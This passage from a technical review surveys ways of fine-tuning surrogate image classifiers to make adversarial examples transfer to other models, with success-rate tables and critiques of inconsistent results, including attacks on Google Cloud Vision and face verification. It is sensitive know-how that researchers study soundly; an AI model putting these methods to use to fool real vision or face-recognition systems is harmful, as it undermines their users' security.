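An exact match would thus make the classifier's confidence depend on how typical an image is, when it should depend only on how the classes compare. What the fine-tuning asks the classifier to give up is confidence in correct labels. A two-class network with ReLU activations, the simple on-off functions in most CNNs, makes this clearer. Around any one image, the margin m between its two class outputs is a linear function of the pixels. If the network gives the true label a probability of 1 − r, the two terms of the DCG loss add up to

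‖∇ₓm‖² · r · (3r − 2)

This is zero when the network is certain and, for a given slope of the margin, lowest at r = 1/3. The DCG loss therefore favors giving the true label a probability of about two-thirds, while the classification loss favors certainty. A network could lose this much confidence without changing its predictions, since the true label would still be the most probable. In practice, though, the ResNet-50 that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned also lost accuracy on ImageNet, falling from 76.13% to 61.06%.

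Three other versions of ResNet-50, fine-tuned with extra data augmentation or to imitate stronger models, reached between 77.5% and 80.7% accuracy. Yet PGD on them succeeded against Inception-v3 at most 27.7% of the time, compared with 95.6% on the DRA surrogate. So further training alone doesn't explain the gain.

### Untargeted results

The main ImageNet test used ten steps of PGD with ε = 16/255 on 5,000 validation images that all the surrogate models classified correctly. The table shows success rates in percent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The third column gives the best of five other attacks on the standard ResNet-50.

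| Target | PGD, standard surrogate | Best other attack, standard surrogate | PGD, DRA surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 53.0 | 83.6 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 61.3 | 92.5 | 99.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.6 | 88.4 | 99.6 |
| SENet-154 | 24.8 | 64.2 | 93.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 20.9 | 54.6 | 95.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 17.6 | 46.8 | 92.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.5 |

Tuning improved on plain PGD by about 38 percentage points or more for every target in the table. The gain was largest for the Inception models, which the standard surrogate rarely fooled. The vision transformer was still the hardest target, and about 41% of the adversarial images failed to fool it.

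Zhu and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned three other surrogates, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. Across all four surrogates, the success rate ranged from 91.0% to 99.9% against other CNNs and from 52.1% to 58.5% against the ViT.

Some of the paper's baseline results are inconsistent. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, PGD's success rate against ResNet-152 is 52.76% in one table and 43.76% in another, although the largest reported standard deviation is below one percentage point. This difference is small compared with DRA's gain on the same pair, which brought the success rate to 98.78% with the tuned surrogate. But other researchers who re-tested DRA got conflicting results on the size of its advantage, so these rates may not hold in other test setups.

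More elaborate attacks didn't always help on the tuned surrogate. Replacing PGD with MI-FGSM slightly lowered success against all eight CNN targets. Random resizing and padding raised success against the harder targets, for example from 92.6% to 94.0% against Inception-ResNet-v2. With a tuned DenseNet-121, the skip gradient method cut success against Inception-ResNet-v2 from 92.2% to 70.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that attacks which alter the gradient partly undo the alignment. Gubri and colleagues found that existing techniques consistently improved attacks crafted on their specially trained surrogate, so whether an attack helps seems to depend on how the surrogate was tuned.

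On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and ε = 4/255, DRA fooled VGG19 62.0% of the time, compared with 43.5% for PGD and 48.4% for the skip gradient method. The gain is smaller than on ImageNet, but the perturbation budget was a quarter as large.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked images from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that none of the models had trained on. DRA raised success against Inception-v3 from 59.5% with plain PGD to 99.2%. In the main test, plain PGD had reached 20.9% against the same model. Much of the gap between the two PGD results may come from ImageNet-V2 images that Inception-v3 already misclassified, which would make ImageNet-V2 a less informative test of the attack.

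### Does the attack move images out of the distribution?

To test their explanation of why DRA works, Zhu and colleagues used an energy-based detector, which computes a number from a classifier's outputs and treats low values as a sign that an image comes from outside the training distribution. Adversarial images from the DRA surrogates had lower values than both clean images and images from plain PGD.

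The hypothesis predicts this result, but the detector doesn't measure the density of images directly. It relies on a classifier's outputs, so a strong attack could lower the detector's value by disrupting the classifier, even if the image were no less typical of the data distribution. A generative model trained separately from the classifiers would provide a more independent test.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked the same image on pairs of surrogates and calculated the correlation between the two perturbations. The correlation was close to zero with plain PGD and clearly higher with DRA, so the tuned models shared directions of attack even though they were trained independently. These shared directions could come from the data, but they would also appear if the loss shaped the networks' gradients in a common way.

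They also varied λ, the weight on the DCG loss. Increasing λ from zero improved transfer up to a point, then made it worse. They suggest that too much weight keeps the surrogate from learning features that distinguish the classes. Negative values, which push the two gradients apart, sharply reduced transfer.

The experiment confirms that the DCG loss causes the gain, but it does not show that the gain comes from the surrogate's gradients matching the class score more closely. Changing λ also changes the size and curvature of those gradients, which are the only quantities the loss measures directly. Smoother gradients could improve transfer even if they matched the class score no better.

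### Targeted results

DRA made an even greater difference to targeted attacks. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 300 steps of PGD made VGG19 predict the chosen label for 1.4% of images. Using the DRA surrogate instead raised this to 87.8%. Zhu and colleagues averaged these rates over ten target classes and compared them with those of two stronger methods: Simple, an iterative attack designed for targeted transfer, and TTP, which trains a separate generator for each target class.

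| Surrogate and target | PGD | Simple | TTP | DRA with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to VGG19 | 1.4 | 70.8 | 81.1 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 2.7 | 57.8 | 83.7 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 0.6 | 15.5 | 46.5 | 75.9 |
| VGG19 to Inception-v3 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 70.6 |

DRA's advantage over TTP was larger when the surrogate and target differed more. When the target was the original ResNet-50, Simple succeeded every time and DRA 97.0% of the time. Simple used that network's gradients directly, while the DRA images were made on the fine-tuned version and had to transfer to the original.

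Perturbations made with the DRA surrogate also looked more like the target class. With a budget of 32/255, twice the usual one, a targeted attack on a picture of a tree frog added visible features of corn, the target class. Starting from a plain gray image with no limit on the perturbation, attacking the DRA surrogate produced recognizable features of the target class, while PGD on the standard model produced something closer to noise.

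Bayes' rule is less of a problem for targeted attacks. In the one-pixel example, a targeted attack might start at x = −1, the center of the negative class, and aim for the positive label. The score of the positive class there is 2 and the correct classifier's gradient is 1.762, so they have the same direction and nearly the same size. Moving an image toward typical members of the target class would also fool a correct classifier, while moving it out of its own class in an arbitrary direction would not necessarily do so.

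However, the fine-tuning compares the gradients only for an image's true label. To get a picture of a frog classified as "corn", the targeted attack uses the surrogate's gradient for "corn" on that picture, a gradient the fine-tuning never trains directly. The surrogate has to generalize from pictures of corn, and the high success rates suggest that it does.

DRA also worked on a commercial system, Google Cloud Vision, whose model is not public. Zhu and colleagues submitted 500 images made on ResNet-50. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if the true class was missing from the labels the service returned, and a targeted attack as successful if the chosen class was among them. DRA succeeded on 86.6% of images in the untargeted attack and 48.6% in the targeted one, compared with 50.6% and 8.2% for PGD. The targeted result is stronger evidence, because a service with its own set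 of labels could leave out the true class for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### Aligning gradients without retraining

The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) is meant to achieve the same alignment by adjusting a few settings of an already trained network. *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* (ICLR 2022) reports that adding a little random noise to some images was enough to fool several models, and that adversarial examples made from those images transferred much better than others. The researchers hypothesized that such images lie in regions of low density, where models have had little training. DRA depends on the same assumption, that real classifiers go wrong where data are sparse.

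IAA is designed to match the attack direction to the gradient of the joint density of images and labels, p(x, y). Since p(x, y) = p(x|y) · p(y) and p(y) doesn't depend on the pixels, this gradient is the class score used in DRA. The objection from Bayes' rule therefore applies to IAA too.

The method replaces the network's ReLU activation, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, with a smooth curve called Softplus. It also reduces the weight of the residual modules in the later layers. A residual module computes a correction that the network adds to the signal passing through a shortcut connection, so reducing its weight lets more of the signal and the gradient pass straight through. Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next, chooses how smooth the activation is and how much weight each module gets. It is practical here because there are few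 settings to choose.

IAA is close to the boundary between tuning a surrogate and changing only how an attack uses it. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, classes IAA with the skip gradient method as a change to the network's structure, and DRA as fine-tuning. But unlike the skip gradient method, IAA changes the model's predictions.

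*Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* reports that IAA improved transfer in every case the researchers tested and outperformed the best methods at the time. The comparison did not include DRA, which came later.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a different explanation of why IAA works. It proves that twelve methods, including IAA, reduce interactions between parts of a perturbation. An interaction is the difference between the effect of changing two regions of an image together and the sum of their separate effects. If changing either region alone raises the loss by 1, and changing both raises it by 5, the interaction is 3. A perturbation that relies on such combinations may fail on a model that combines the regions differently. A loss that is linear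 in the pixels has no interactions, so a smoother network could reduce them whether or not its gradient matched the class score.

### From tuned classifiers to generative models

*TransAudio* (2023) applies DRA's loss to audio. It fine-tunes a speech-recognition model with a loss that combines the usual training loss with a second term, calculated for each piece of text in the transcript. This term is the squared distance between the gradient of the model's log probability for that piece of text and the score of audio containing it. The objection from Bayes' rule applies here too, because a correct speech recognizer's gradient equals that score minus the score of all audio.

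Most of the later work uses a generative model, usually a diffusion model, to estimate the distribution instead of making a classifier's gradient imitate it. A diffusion model learns an estimate of the score by learning to remove noise from images step by step. *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation* (2024) describes an attack on models that label every pixel of an image. The attacker uses a diffusion model to estimate the score of images with a given labeling and the score of images in general, then subtracts the second from the first. By Bayes' rule, the result is the gradient that a correct segmentation model would have, so the attacker doesn't need a surrogate segmentation model. The attack depends on accurate score estimates, which the researchers acknowledge can be biased when training data are limited.

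Other attacks use an ordinary surrogate without fine-tuning it and generate the adversarial image with a diffusion model. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adds adversarial guidance at every denoising step and uses a surrogate to identify which parts of the image to preserve. The resulting image looks natural, but the change to each pixel need not stay within a small limit.

A simulation in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) gives some support to following the data distribution. It used artificial data from three Gaussian classes, which made it possible to calculate a perfect diffusion model. The target was a small neural network and the surrogate was a linear classifier. Across 100 samples, following the surrogate's gradient during denoising fooled the target 29% of the time, because samples often crossed the surrogate's decision boundary but not the target's.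 Steering the denoising toward the second most likely class fooled the target every time.

So with a perfect model of the data, following the distribution worked much better than following a poorly matched surrogate. But moving a sample toward another class may make it actually belong to that class, and the target model's new label would then be correct. DRA limits this risk with its perturbation budget, which keeps the altered image close to the original.

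## What does a surrogate gain by imitating a second model?

A classifier gives every class a probability, so two networks can give an image the same label but different probabilities for the other classes. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) use these differences to fine-tune a surrogate. Their method, Model Alignment, brings a trained classifier's predictions closer to those of an independently trained witness model, whose weights stay fixed.

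Unlike the Meta-Transfer Attack, Model Alignment uses only clean training images, so it doesn't have to differentiate through an attack, and it takes just one epoch. However, its loss doesn't measure transfer, so any gain in transfer is a side effect of the imitation.

### Matching the predictions

The alignment loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the witness gives class i the probability pᵢ and the surrogate gives it qᵢ, then

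KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog. For one picture, the witness's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the surrogate's are 0.99 and 0.01. With natural logarithms,

KL = 0.8 · log(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.01) ≈ −0.17 + 0.60 = 0.43

If fine-tuning moves the surrogate to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence drops to 0.04. Both networks label the picture "cat" throughout, and only the surrogate's confidence has changed.

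A network computes a score for each class before turning the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the surrogate's score for class i is qᵢ − pᵢ, where qᵢ is the surrogate's probability for that class and pᵢ is the witness's. For "cat" this is 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19, so fine-tuning lowers the score. The ordinary label gives "cat" a probability of 1, so the derivative would be 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and training on that label would raise the score slightly. Researchers call the witness's full set of probabilities a soft label, and a label that puts all the probability on one class a one-hot label.

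Ma and colleagues base the method on the hypothesis that networks learn two kinds of features. Some are meaningful to people and similar from model to model. Others are imperceptible to people and depend on the network's architecture, starting weights and training. A surrogate that has to reproduce another network's predictions should rely more on the shared features, and attacks on it should exploit them. In support, Ma and colleagues found that perturbations from aligned surrogates contained more low-frequency content (broad patterns rather than fine texture). But alignment also shrank the surrogate's input gradients, so a smoother loss surface is another possible explanation.

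### Results with different witnesses

Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 4/255. For each surrogate-target pair, they used 1,000 ImageNet images that both models classified correctly and on which a direct attack on either model succeeded. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 surrogate. The second column gives the success rate (%) before alignment, and the others give the change in percentage points with each witness.

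| Target | Before alignment | ResNet-50 witness | DenseNet-121 witness | ResNet-18 witness | ViT-B/16 witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.5 | +9.6 | +9.4 | +35.3 | −9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 61.5 | +9.9 | +10.8 | +26.6 | −19.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 53.0 | +8.1 | +8.4 | +25.2 | −17.5 |
| VGG19 | 43.5 | +6.6 | +8.4 | +24.4 | −10.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.6 | +9.0 | +12.4 | +27.9 | −12.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 36.1 | +4.8 | +7.2 | +19.2 | −8.5 |
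| ViT-B/16 | 18.9 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.6 | −1.1 |
| Swin | 22.7 | +2.7 | +2.6 | +9.6 | −4.2 |

Aligning the ResNet-50 surrogate with an independently trained ResNet-50 moderately improved its attacks on CNNs, even though the two models had the same architecture. Aligning it with the much smaller ResNet-18 raised success rates by 19 to 35 points. ResNet-18 is not itself a better surrogate, since attacks crafted on an untuned ResNet-18 fooled VGG19 43.0% of the time, about as often as those crafted on the untuned ResNet-50. Attacks crafted on the aligned ResNet-50 fooled VGG19 67.9% of the time.

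The ViT-B/16 witness made the surrogate worse against every target, including ViT-B/16 itself. With this witness, three other CNN surrogates also did worse against every CNN target, except for one gain of half a point.

A ViT surrogate, in contrast, gained from witnesses from both families. Aligning ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50 raised success against CNNs by 12 to 18 points, but only to between 31% and 41%. Against three plain ViTs of different sizes, the same CNN witness added 29 to 43 points, while a second ViT-B/16 as witness added only 22 to 24. The CNN witness therefore helped more against ViTs than against CNNs, which suggests that alignment does not work only by making the surrogate resemble the witness.

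Adding more witnesses made little difference. When Ma and colleagues aligned ResNet-50 with four ResNet-18 models instead of one, the gain against Inception-v3 rose from 19.2 to 21.8 points, and the gain against VGG19 rose by less than one point. Replacing a single ResNet-50 witness with a group of ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and a small ViT raised success against Inception-v3 from 40.8% to 44.2% but lowered it against ResNet-50 from 71.4% to 66.3%.

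The attacker can also match the networks' inner features. One method, HINT, directly compares the outputs of the layer before the final classifier. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ResNet-18 as the witness, HINT added only 5.4 points against VGG19, compared with 24.4 for the KL divergence. Yet with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and the smallest ViT as the witness, it beat the KL divergence on all ten targets. The best quantity to match therefore seems to depend on the architecture.

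Alignment also helped stronger attacks. At ε = 8/255, Ma and colleagues ran seven other attacks on ResNet-50, before and after aligning it with ResNet-18, and alignment improved all of them against all six targets. For example, the success rate of an attack with random resizing and padding rose from 77.8% to 93.2% against Inception-v3. Alignment improved results on two specialized image collections too. On photographs of cars, aligning a Swin transformer with ResNet-50 raised success against a ViT-B from 17.6% to 50.7%.

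### Training a new surrogate on soft labels

An earlier method uses nearly the same loss but starts from random weights. Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022) call the resulting model a Dark Surrogate Model in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*. "Dark knowledge" is an older name for the information in the probabilities a network gives to wrong classes. For instance, a picture of one breed of dog usually shares features with other breeds, and a one-hot label omits this similarity.

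Yang and colleagues take any pre-trained classifier as a teacher, the same role as the witness in Model Alignment. They train the new surrogate to minimize the cross-entropy between its own predictions q and the teacher's predictions p:

−Σᵢ pᵢ · log qᵢ = KL(p‖q) − Σᵢ pᵢ · log pᵢ

The last term depends only on the teacher, so minimizing the cross-entropy is the same as minimizing the KL divergence.

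One obstacle is that a network trained on one-hot labels is almost certain about its training images, so its soft labels for them are nearly one-hot too. Yang and colleagues found this with a ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-10. They therefore alter the images with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. Ordinary CutMix labels the result by area, so an image that is 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture gets the probabilities 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. To train their Dark Surrogate Model, they replace this label with the teacher's prediction for the combined image.

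On CIFAR-10, soft labels helped much only when combined with CutMix. Adversarial examples made with a single FGSM step on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled DenseNet-121 in 73.0% of cases. Training the ResNet-18 on soft labels raised this to 74.1%, and adding CutMix raised it to 90.7%.

An ImageNet experiment separates the effect of the labels from that of the augmentation. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates in several ways. The teacher was another ResNet-18. They then attacked the surrogates with ε = 16/255, using a strong combination of momentum, image transformations and gradient smoothing. The table gives success rates in percent.

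| Surrogate's training | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 81.7 | 75.3 | 66.4 |
| CutMix with its ordinary labels | 74.0 | 67.0 | 57.4 |
| CutMix with the teacher's soft labels | 92.4 | 89.9 | 84.0 |

The last two rows differ only in their labels, and changing the labels turned CutMix from harmful to helpful. In another test, Yang and colleagues blended soft and one-hot labels in different proportions, as an earlier method had done. Transfer improved steadily as the share of soft labels rose, and was best with soft labels alone.

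The method also worked for targeted attacks. Here the teacher was already a strong surrogate, a ResNet-18 with very mild adversarial training. Training a new ResNet-18 on the teacher's soft labels raised targeted success against Inception-v3 from 46.2% to 63.1%. In face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person, a dark surrogate raised the success of impersonation against the ArcFace model from 60.6% to 76.8%.

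The attacker has to train a whole network for this, which took 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, while Model Alignment adjusts an existing one in a single epoch.

### Why do some witnesses help more than others?

Ma and colleagues cite earlier research to explain why a ViT witness hurt CNN surrogates. That research found that more layers have to change in a ResNet to match a ViT's early features than in a ViT to match a ResNet's features. Imitating a CNN may therefore be easier for a ViT surrogate than imitating a ViT is for a CNN surrogate.

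Ma and colleagues did not directly test whether difficulty in imitating a ViT explains the result. They measured how similar the surrogate and witness became for only two pairs, ResNet-50 with ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 with the smallest ViT, and both models in each pair belong to the same family. Difficulty in imitation would also more naturally explain a small gain than a loss of 19 points.

Their witnesses differed in training recipe as well as architecture. The CNNs trained for 90 epochs with random resizing, cropping and flipping. The ViTs trained for 300 epochs with further augmentations, including CutMix, and with label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the true class to the others. Yang and colleagues found that training a ResNet-18 with ordinary CutMix made it a worse surrogate. A CNN that imitates a ViT trained this way might pick up a similar weakness and lose transferability,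 while a ViT that imitates a CNN might lose some of that weakness. This explanation fits the results but is equally untested. Training a ViT witness with the CNN recipe would help separate the two explanations.

There is better evidence that small witnesses help more. Aligning ResNet-101 with ResNet-18 added 28 to 41 points against CNNs, while aligning it with ResNet-50 added 10 to 20. When the surrogate was ResNet-18 and the witness was larger, alignment did almost nothing or made transfer worse. Among ViTs, too, the smallest witness helped the larger surrogates most. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small network has too little capacity for imperceptible features, so it relies on the meaningful ones that other models share. Their frequency analysis used only small witnesses, so it does not show whether this effect would be weaker with a large one.

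They measure capacity by the number of parameters, which can't fully explain the results. DenseNet-121 has fewer parameters than ResNet-18 (about 8 million versus 12 million), yet it added 8.4 points against VGG19 while ResNet-18 added 24.4. The dark surrogates show the same ordering. With a DenseNet-121 surrogate attacking Inception-ResNet-v2, Yang and colleagues reached 94.5% using a ResNet-18 teacher and 89.6% using a DenseNet-121 teacher. They leave the choice of the best teacher as an open problem.

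The witness model's confidence may matter more than its size. A less accurate network usually fits its training images less closely, so it produces softer labels. CutMix helped by making labels softer, but it also changes the images. Neither paper compares small and large witnesses that are equally confident, which would be a fairer test.

### Spatial Adversarial Alignment

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* that matching the final predictions is not enough when the two architectures differ. Their method, Spatial Adversarial Alignment (SAA), keeps the prediction-matching loss, which they call the global loss, and adds two others.

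The local loss compares what the networks find in different parts of the image. In the last layers of a CNN, the features form a grid, with one set of numbers for each region. A ViT has a similar grid, because it cuts the image into patches. SAA applies each network's final classifier to every region separately. The class with the highest score in the witness becomes that region's pseudo-label, and the surrogate trains to predict it:

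L_local = average over regions r of [ −log q_r(c_r) ]

Here c_r is the witness's top class for region r, and q_r(c_r) is the probability that the surrogate gives it there.

This adds information because two networks can give the same score for a whole image and still differ on where the object is. A ResNet, for example, averages its regional features before a linear classifier, so its score for the whole image is the average of its regional scores. With only two regions, scores of 3 and −1 for "cat" give the same average as scores of 1 and 1. Surprisingly, one-hot labels worked better than soft ones for this loss, with an average success rate of 63.9% compared with 57.8%.

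The adversarial loss repeats the comparison on altered images. SAA first attacks the surrogate, starting from the clean image x:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ KL between the surrogate's prediction for xₜ and the witness's prediction for x) )

An adversarial perturbation moves the surrogate's prediction away from the witness's prediction for the clean image. Both networks then process the adversarial image, and fine-tuning brings the surrogate's global and local outputs closer to the witness's. If the image doesn't fool the witness, the surrogate learns to resist it, much as in adversarial training. Otherwise, the surrogate learns to make a similar mistake.

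The full objective is

L_SAA = L_global(x) + 0.2 · L_local(x) + 0.02 · [ L_global(x′) + 0.02 · L_local(x′) ]

where x′ is the adversarial image. Despite its small weight, the adversarial part accounts for most of the cost. One epoch on ImageNet took about ten hours on a single graphics card, eight of them spent on making adversarial examples. Model Alignment took two hours.

Chen and colleagues attacked the surrogates with ten steps of MI-FGSM at ε = 16/255. The models were six CNNs and four transformers, and the table gives each surrogate's average success rate, in percent, against the other nine. The paper's averages for the ViT-B surrogate include ViT-B itself and omit ResNet-50, so the ViT-B rows here are new averages of the published rates.

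| Surrogate | Witness | Before alignment | Model Alignment | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 58.8 |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 42.2 | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | 42.2 | 53.5 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Swin-B | 42.2 | 44.4 | 57.5 |
| ViT-B | ResNet-50 | 47.2 | 57.8 | 84.1 |
| ViT-B | DenseNet-121 | 47.2 | 80.9 | 89.6 |
| ViT-B | ViT-B | 47.2 | 45.5 | 55.0 |
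| ViT-B | Swin-B | 47.2 | 56.0 | 76.7 |

SAA beat Model Alignment in every row. DenseNet-121 was the best witness for both surrogates, though it had a slight advantage because it is also one of the nine targets. Without that target, the ResNet-50 surrogate's averages with this witness would be 61.0% for Model Alignment and 73.5% for SAA, compared with 40.6% before alignment.

In the rows where surrogate and witness share an architecture, the witness was probably a copy of the surrogate. Before alignment, the cosine similarity between their features was exactly 1.0000 for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B, and independently trained networks would not match so perfectly. If the witness was a copy, the global loss starts near zero and Model Alignment has almost nothing to learn, which would explain its poor results in these rows. SAA still gained 16.6 points with ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues credit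 the adversarial loss for this gain, so part of SAA's benefit seems to come from training on the surrogate's own adversarial examples.

The advantage narrows when the attack is already strong. With a ViT-B witness, SAA raised the success rate of a combination of four attack techniques on ResNet-50 from 86.9% to 92.0%. Success rose with longer training until about the ninth epoch. Ma and colleagues had stopped after one epoch because they expected longer alignment to overfit to the witness.

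### Where the two papers disagree

The two papers report opposite effects when a ResNet-50 surrogate imitates ViT-B through Model Alignment. Ma and colleagues found that transfer fell against all ten of their targets, while Chen and colleagues found that it rose against all nine of theirs, from 42.2% to 53.5% on average. The papers also disagree about DenseNet-121 as a surrogate. Its transfer fell by up to 13 points when it imitated ViT-B in the first paper and rose by about 12 points on average in the second.

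The experiments differ in several ways. Chen and colleagues used momentum and allowed perturbations four times as large. They attacked a standard set of 1,000 images, while Ma and colleagues selected images separately for each pair of models. Chen and colleagues also downloaded weights from a public library, while Ma and colleagues trained their own models, so the training recipes for the witness and surrogate may have differed. Image selection could shift all the success rates up or down, but it is less likely to turn a gain against every target into a loss. The perturbation size, the attack and the training recipes are more plausible causes. Neither paper varies them one at a time with a ViT witness.

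In the tables by Chen and colleagues, Model Alignment with a Swin-B surrogate gives exactly the same result on each of the ten targets whether the witness is ViT-B or Swin-B. Two different witnesses would almost never produce this, so at least one of the rows is probably a copying error, which adds to the uncertainty.

The experiment that measures what each loss contributes has another problem. Chen and colleagues state that it uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ViT-B as the witness, but every entry in its row for the global loss alone, which averages 45.8%, matches the Model Alignment result with the ResNet-50 witness. The ViT-B row in the main comparison averages 53.5%. Adding the local loss gave 50.1%, which is a gain of 4.3 points from 45.8% but a drop of 3.4 points from 53.5%. The full method's 63.9% is the same in both tables, so SAA's overall gain over Model Alignment with the ViT-B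 witness would be 10.4 points instead of 18.1.

The success rates against transformers are also inconsistent. Plain MI-FGSM on the untuned ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 9.4% of the time in one table and 26.3% in another, while the results for all the CNN targets are the same in both.

In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues independently tested two of the three methods, leaving out SAA. Model Alignment averaged 66.1% and the Dark Surrogate Model 58.3%, both well above the 38.3% for an untuned ResNet-50. Against the benchmark's ViT, Model Alignment reached 38.4%, up from 14.5%. Wang and colleagues used the dark surrogate that its developers had trained, so the gap between the two methods may partly reflect differences between the underlying networks.

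## Can a surrogate be tuned on its own adversarial examples?

Part of Spatial Adversarial Alignment's benefit seems to come from the surrogate's own adversarial examples, and three other methods depend mainly on them. Adversarial Weight Tuning and BMAT change the surrogate's weights during an attack and restore them afterward. The Affordable and Generalizable Substitute framework trains a new surrogate that the attacker can keep.

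### Adjusting the weights during an attack

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, alternate between changing the image and changing the surrogate. The image update raises the surrogate's loss, as in any attack. The weight update then lowers the loss on the same image, so the surrogate becomes harder to fool as the attack proceeds. At step t, the loss for the weights is

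L_AWT(θ) = L(θ, xₜ, y) + L(θ, x, y)

The first term trains the surrogate to resist the current adversarial image xₜ, much as adversarial training would. The second keeps the surrogate accurate on the clean image x.

Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT) also favors weights around which this loss stays low:

minimize over θ, maximize over η with ‖η‖₂ ≤ ρ: L_AWT(θ + η)

Here η is a small change to the weights. AWT approximates the worst such change with one uphill step, then updates the weights:

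θ̂ = θ + β · ∇L_AWT(θ)

θ ← θ − r · ∇L_AWT(θ̂)

The second line computes the gradient at the uphill point θ̂ but applies the update to the original θ. Chen and colleagues set β = 0.005 and the learning rate r = 0.002. To first order, the loss at the uphill point is L_AWT(θ) + β‖∇L_AWT(θ)‖², so minimizing it also penalizes a steep slope. For a single weight w with loss cw²/2, the update is 1 + βc times as large as in ordinary gradient descent, and this factor grows with the curvature c.

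The attack has ten rounds, each with four steps:

1. Update the weights, using the clean image and the current adversarial image.
2. Pick 20 random points near the adversarial image and compute the input gradient at each.
3. Take a small step against the gradient from each point, compute the gradient again, and average all the results.
4. Add the average to the momentum and move every pixel by a signed step.

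After the last round, the attacker restores the original weights. In the first round the adversarial image is still the clean image, so only nine of the ten weight updates involve a perturbation.

Chen and colleagues call AWT data-free because, unlike DRA, it needs only the image under attack and its label. It has to start from a classifier already trained on ImageNet, so it avoids further training but still needs a good initial model.

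### The argument from flatness

The theoretical argument for AWT starts with a simplified target that has the surrogate's architecture but slightly different weights, θ + η. Chen and colleagues' first proposition states that for any small η, some small shift δ in the image x makes the changed network's output on x nearly equal to the original network's output on x + δ. If this holds, an adversarial image that still fools the surrogate after small shifts should also fool networks with slightly different weights.

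The worst shift of length α lowers the loss by about α times the length of the input gradient. The attacker should therefore

maximize over x′: L(θ, x′, y) − α · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)‖₂

The best adversarial image has a high loss and a small gradient, so it lies on a flat peak of the loss surface.

However, the proof of the proposition doesn't support this argument. It shows that a small change in the weights and a small shift in the image each barely affect the output, so the two resulting outputs must be close. They would also be close with no shift at all, so the proof doesn't establish that a shift can reproduce the effect of changing the weights. It also doesn't cover targets with other architectures, or independently trained targets whose weights are far from the surrogate's.

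The argument then moves from flat peaks to weight tuning by expanding the loss along the last attack step:

L(θ, xₜ, y) ≈ L(θ, xₜ₋₁, y) + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) · ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ₋₁, y)

The attack moves roughly along the gradient, so the last term grows with the gradient's size. Tuning the weights to lower the left side can therefore shrink the gradient, but it can instead lower the loss at the previous image and leave the gradient unchanged.

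A second proposition links smoothness in the pixels to smoothness in the weights by stating that the sizes of the input gradient and the weight gradient are positively correlated. Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.93 across images, but the network's confidence could explain this. In a linear classifier with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and the loss log(1 + exp(−y · w·x)), the input gradient is −r · y · w and the weight gradient is −r · y · x, where r is the probability assigned to the wrong label. Both gradients are small when r is near 0, which is when the classifier assigns the right label a probability near 1. This kind of correlation would appear across images even with the weights fixed, so it doesn't show that tuning the weights to shrink one gradient would shrink the other.

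The theory also suggests a way to predict transfer without a target, by adding random noise to the surrogate's weights and measuring how much its outputs on adversarial images change. Smaller changes should mean better transfer. AWT had the smallest change of nine attacks, but the measure ranked some of the others wrongly. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and the smallest amount of noise, MI-FGSM had a smaller change than Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN), an attack that looks for flat regions of the loss without changing the weights. But MI-FGSM fooled ViT-B/16 only 11.7% of the time, compared with 49.2% for PGN.

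### How much do the weight updates add?

AWT's image updates closely follow PGN's, so comparing the two is the best available way to isolate the effect of tuning the weights. Chen and colleagues tested both with ε = 16/255. They also tested Neighborhood Conditional Sampling (NCS), another attack that seeks flat regions with fixed weights. The table gives average success rates, in percent, against seven CNNs and nine transformers. The averages were calculated for this report from the published rates and exclude attacks on the surrogate itself.

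| Surrogate | Targets | PGN | NCS | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
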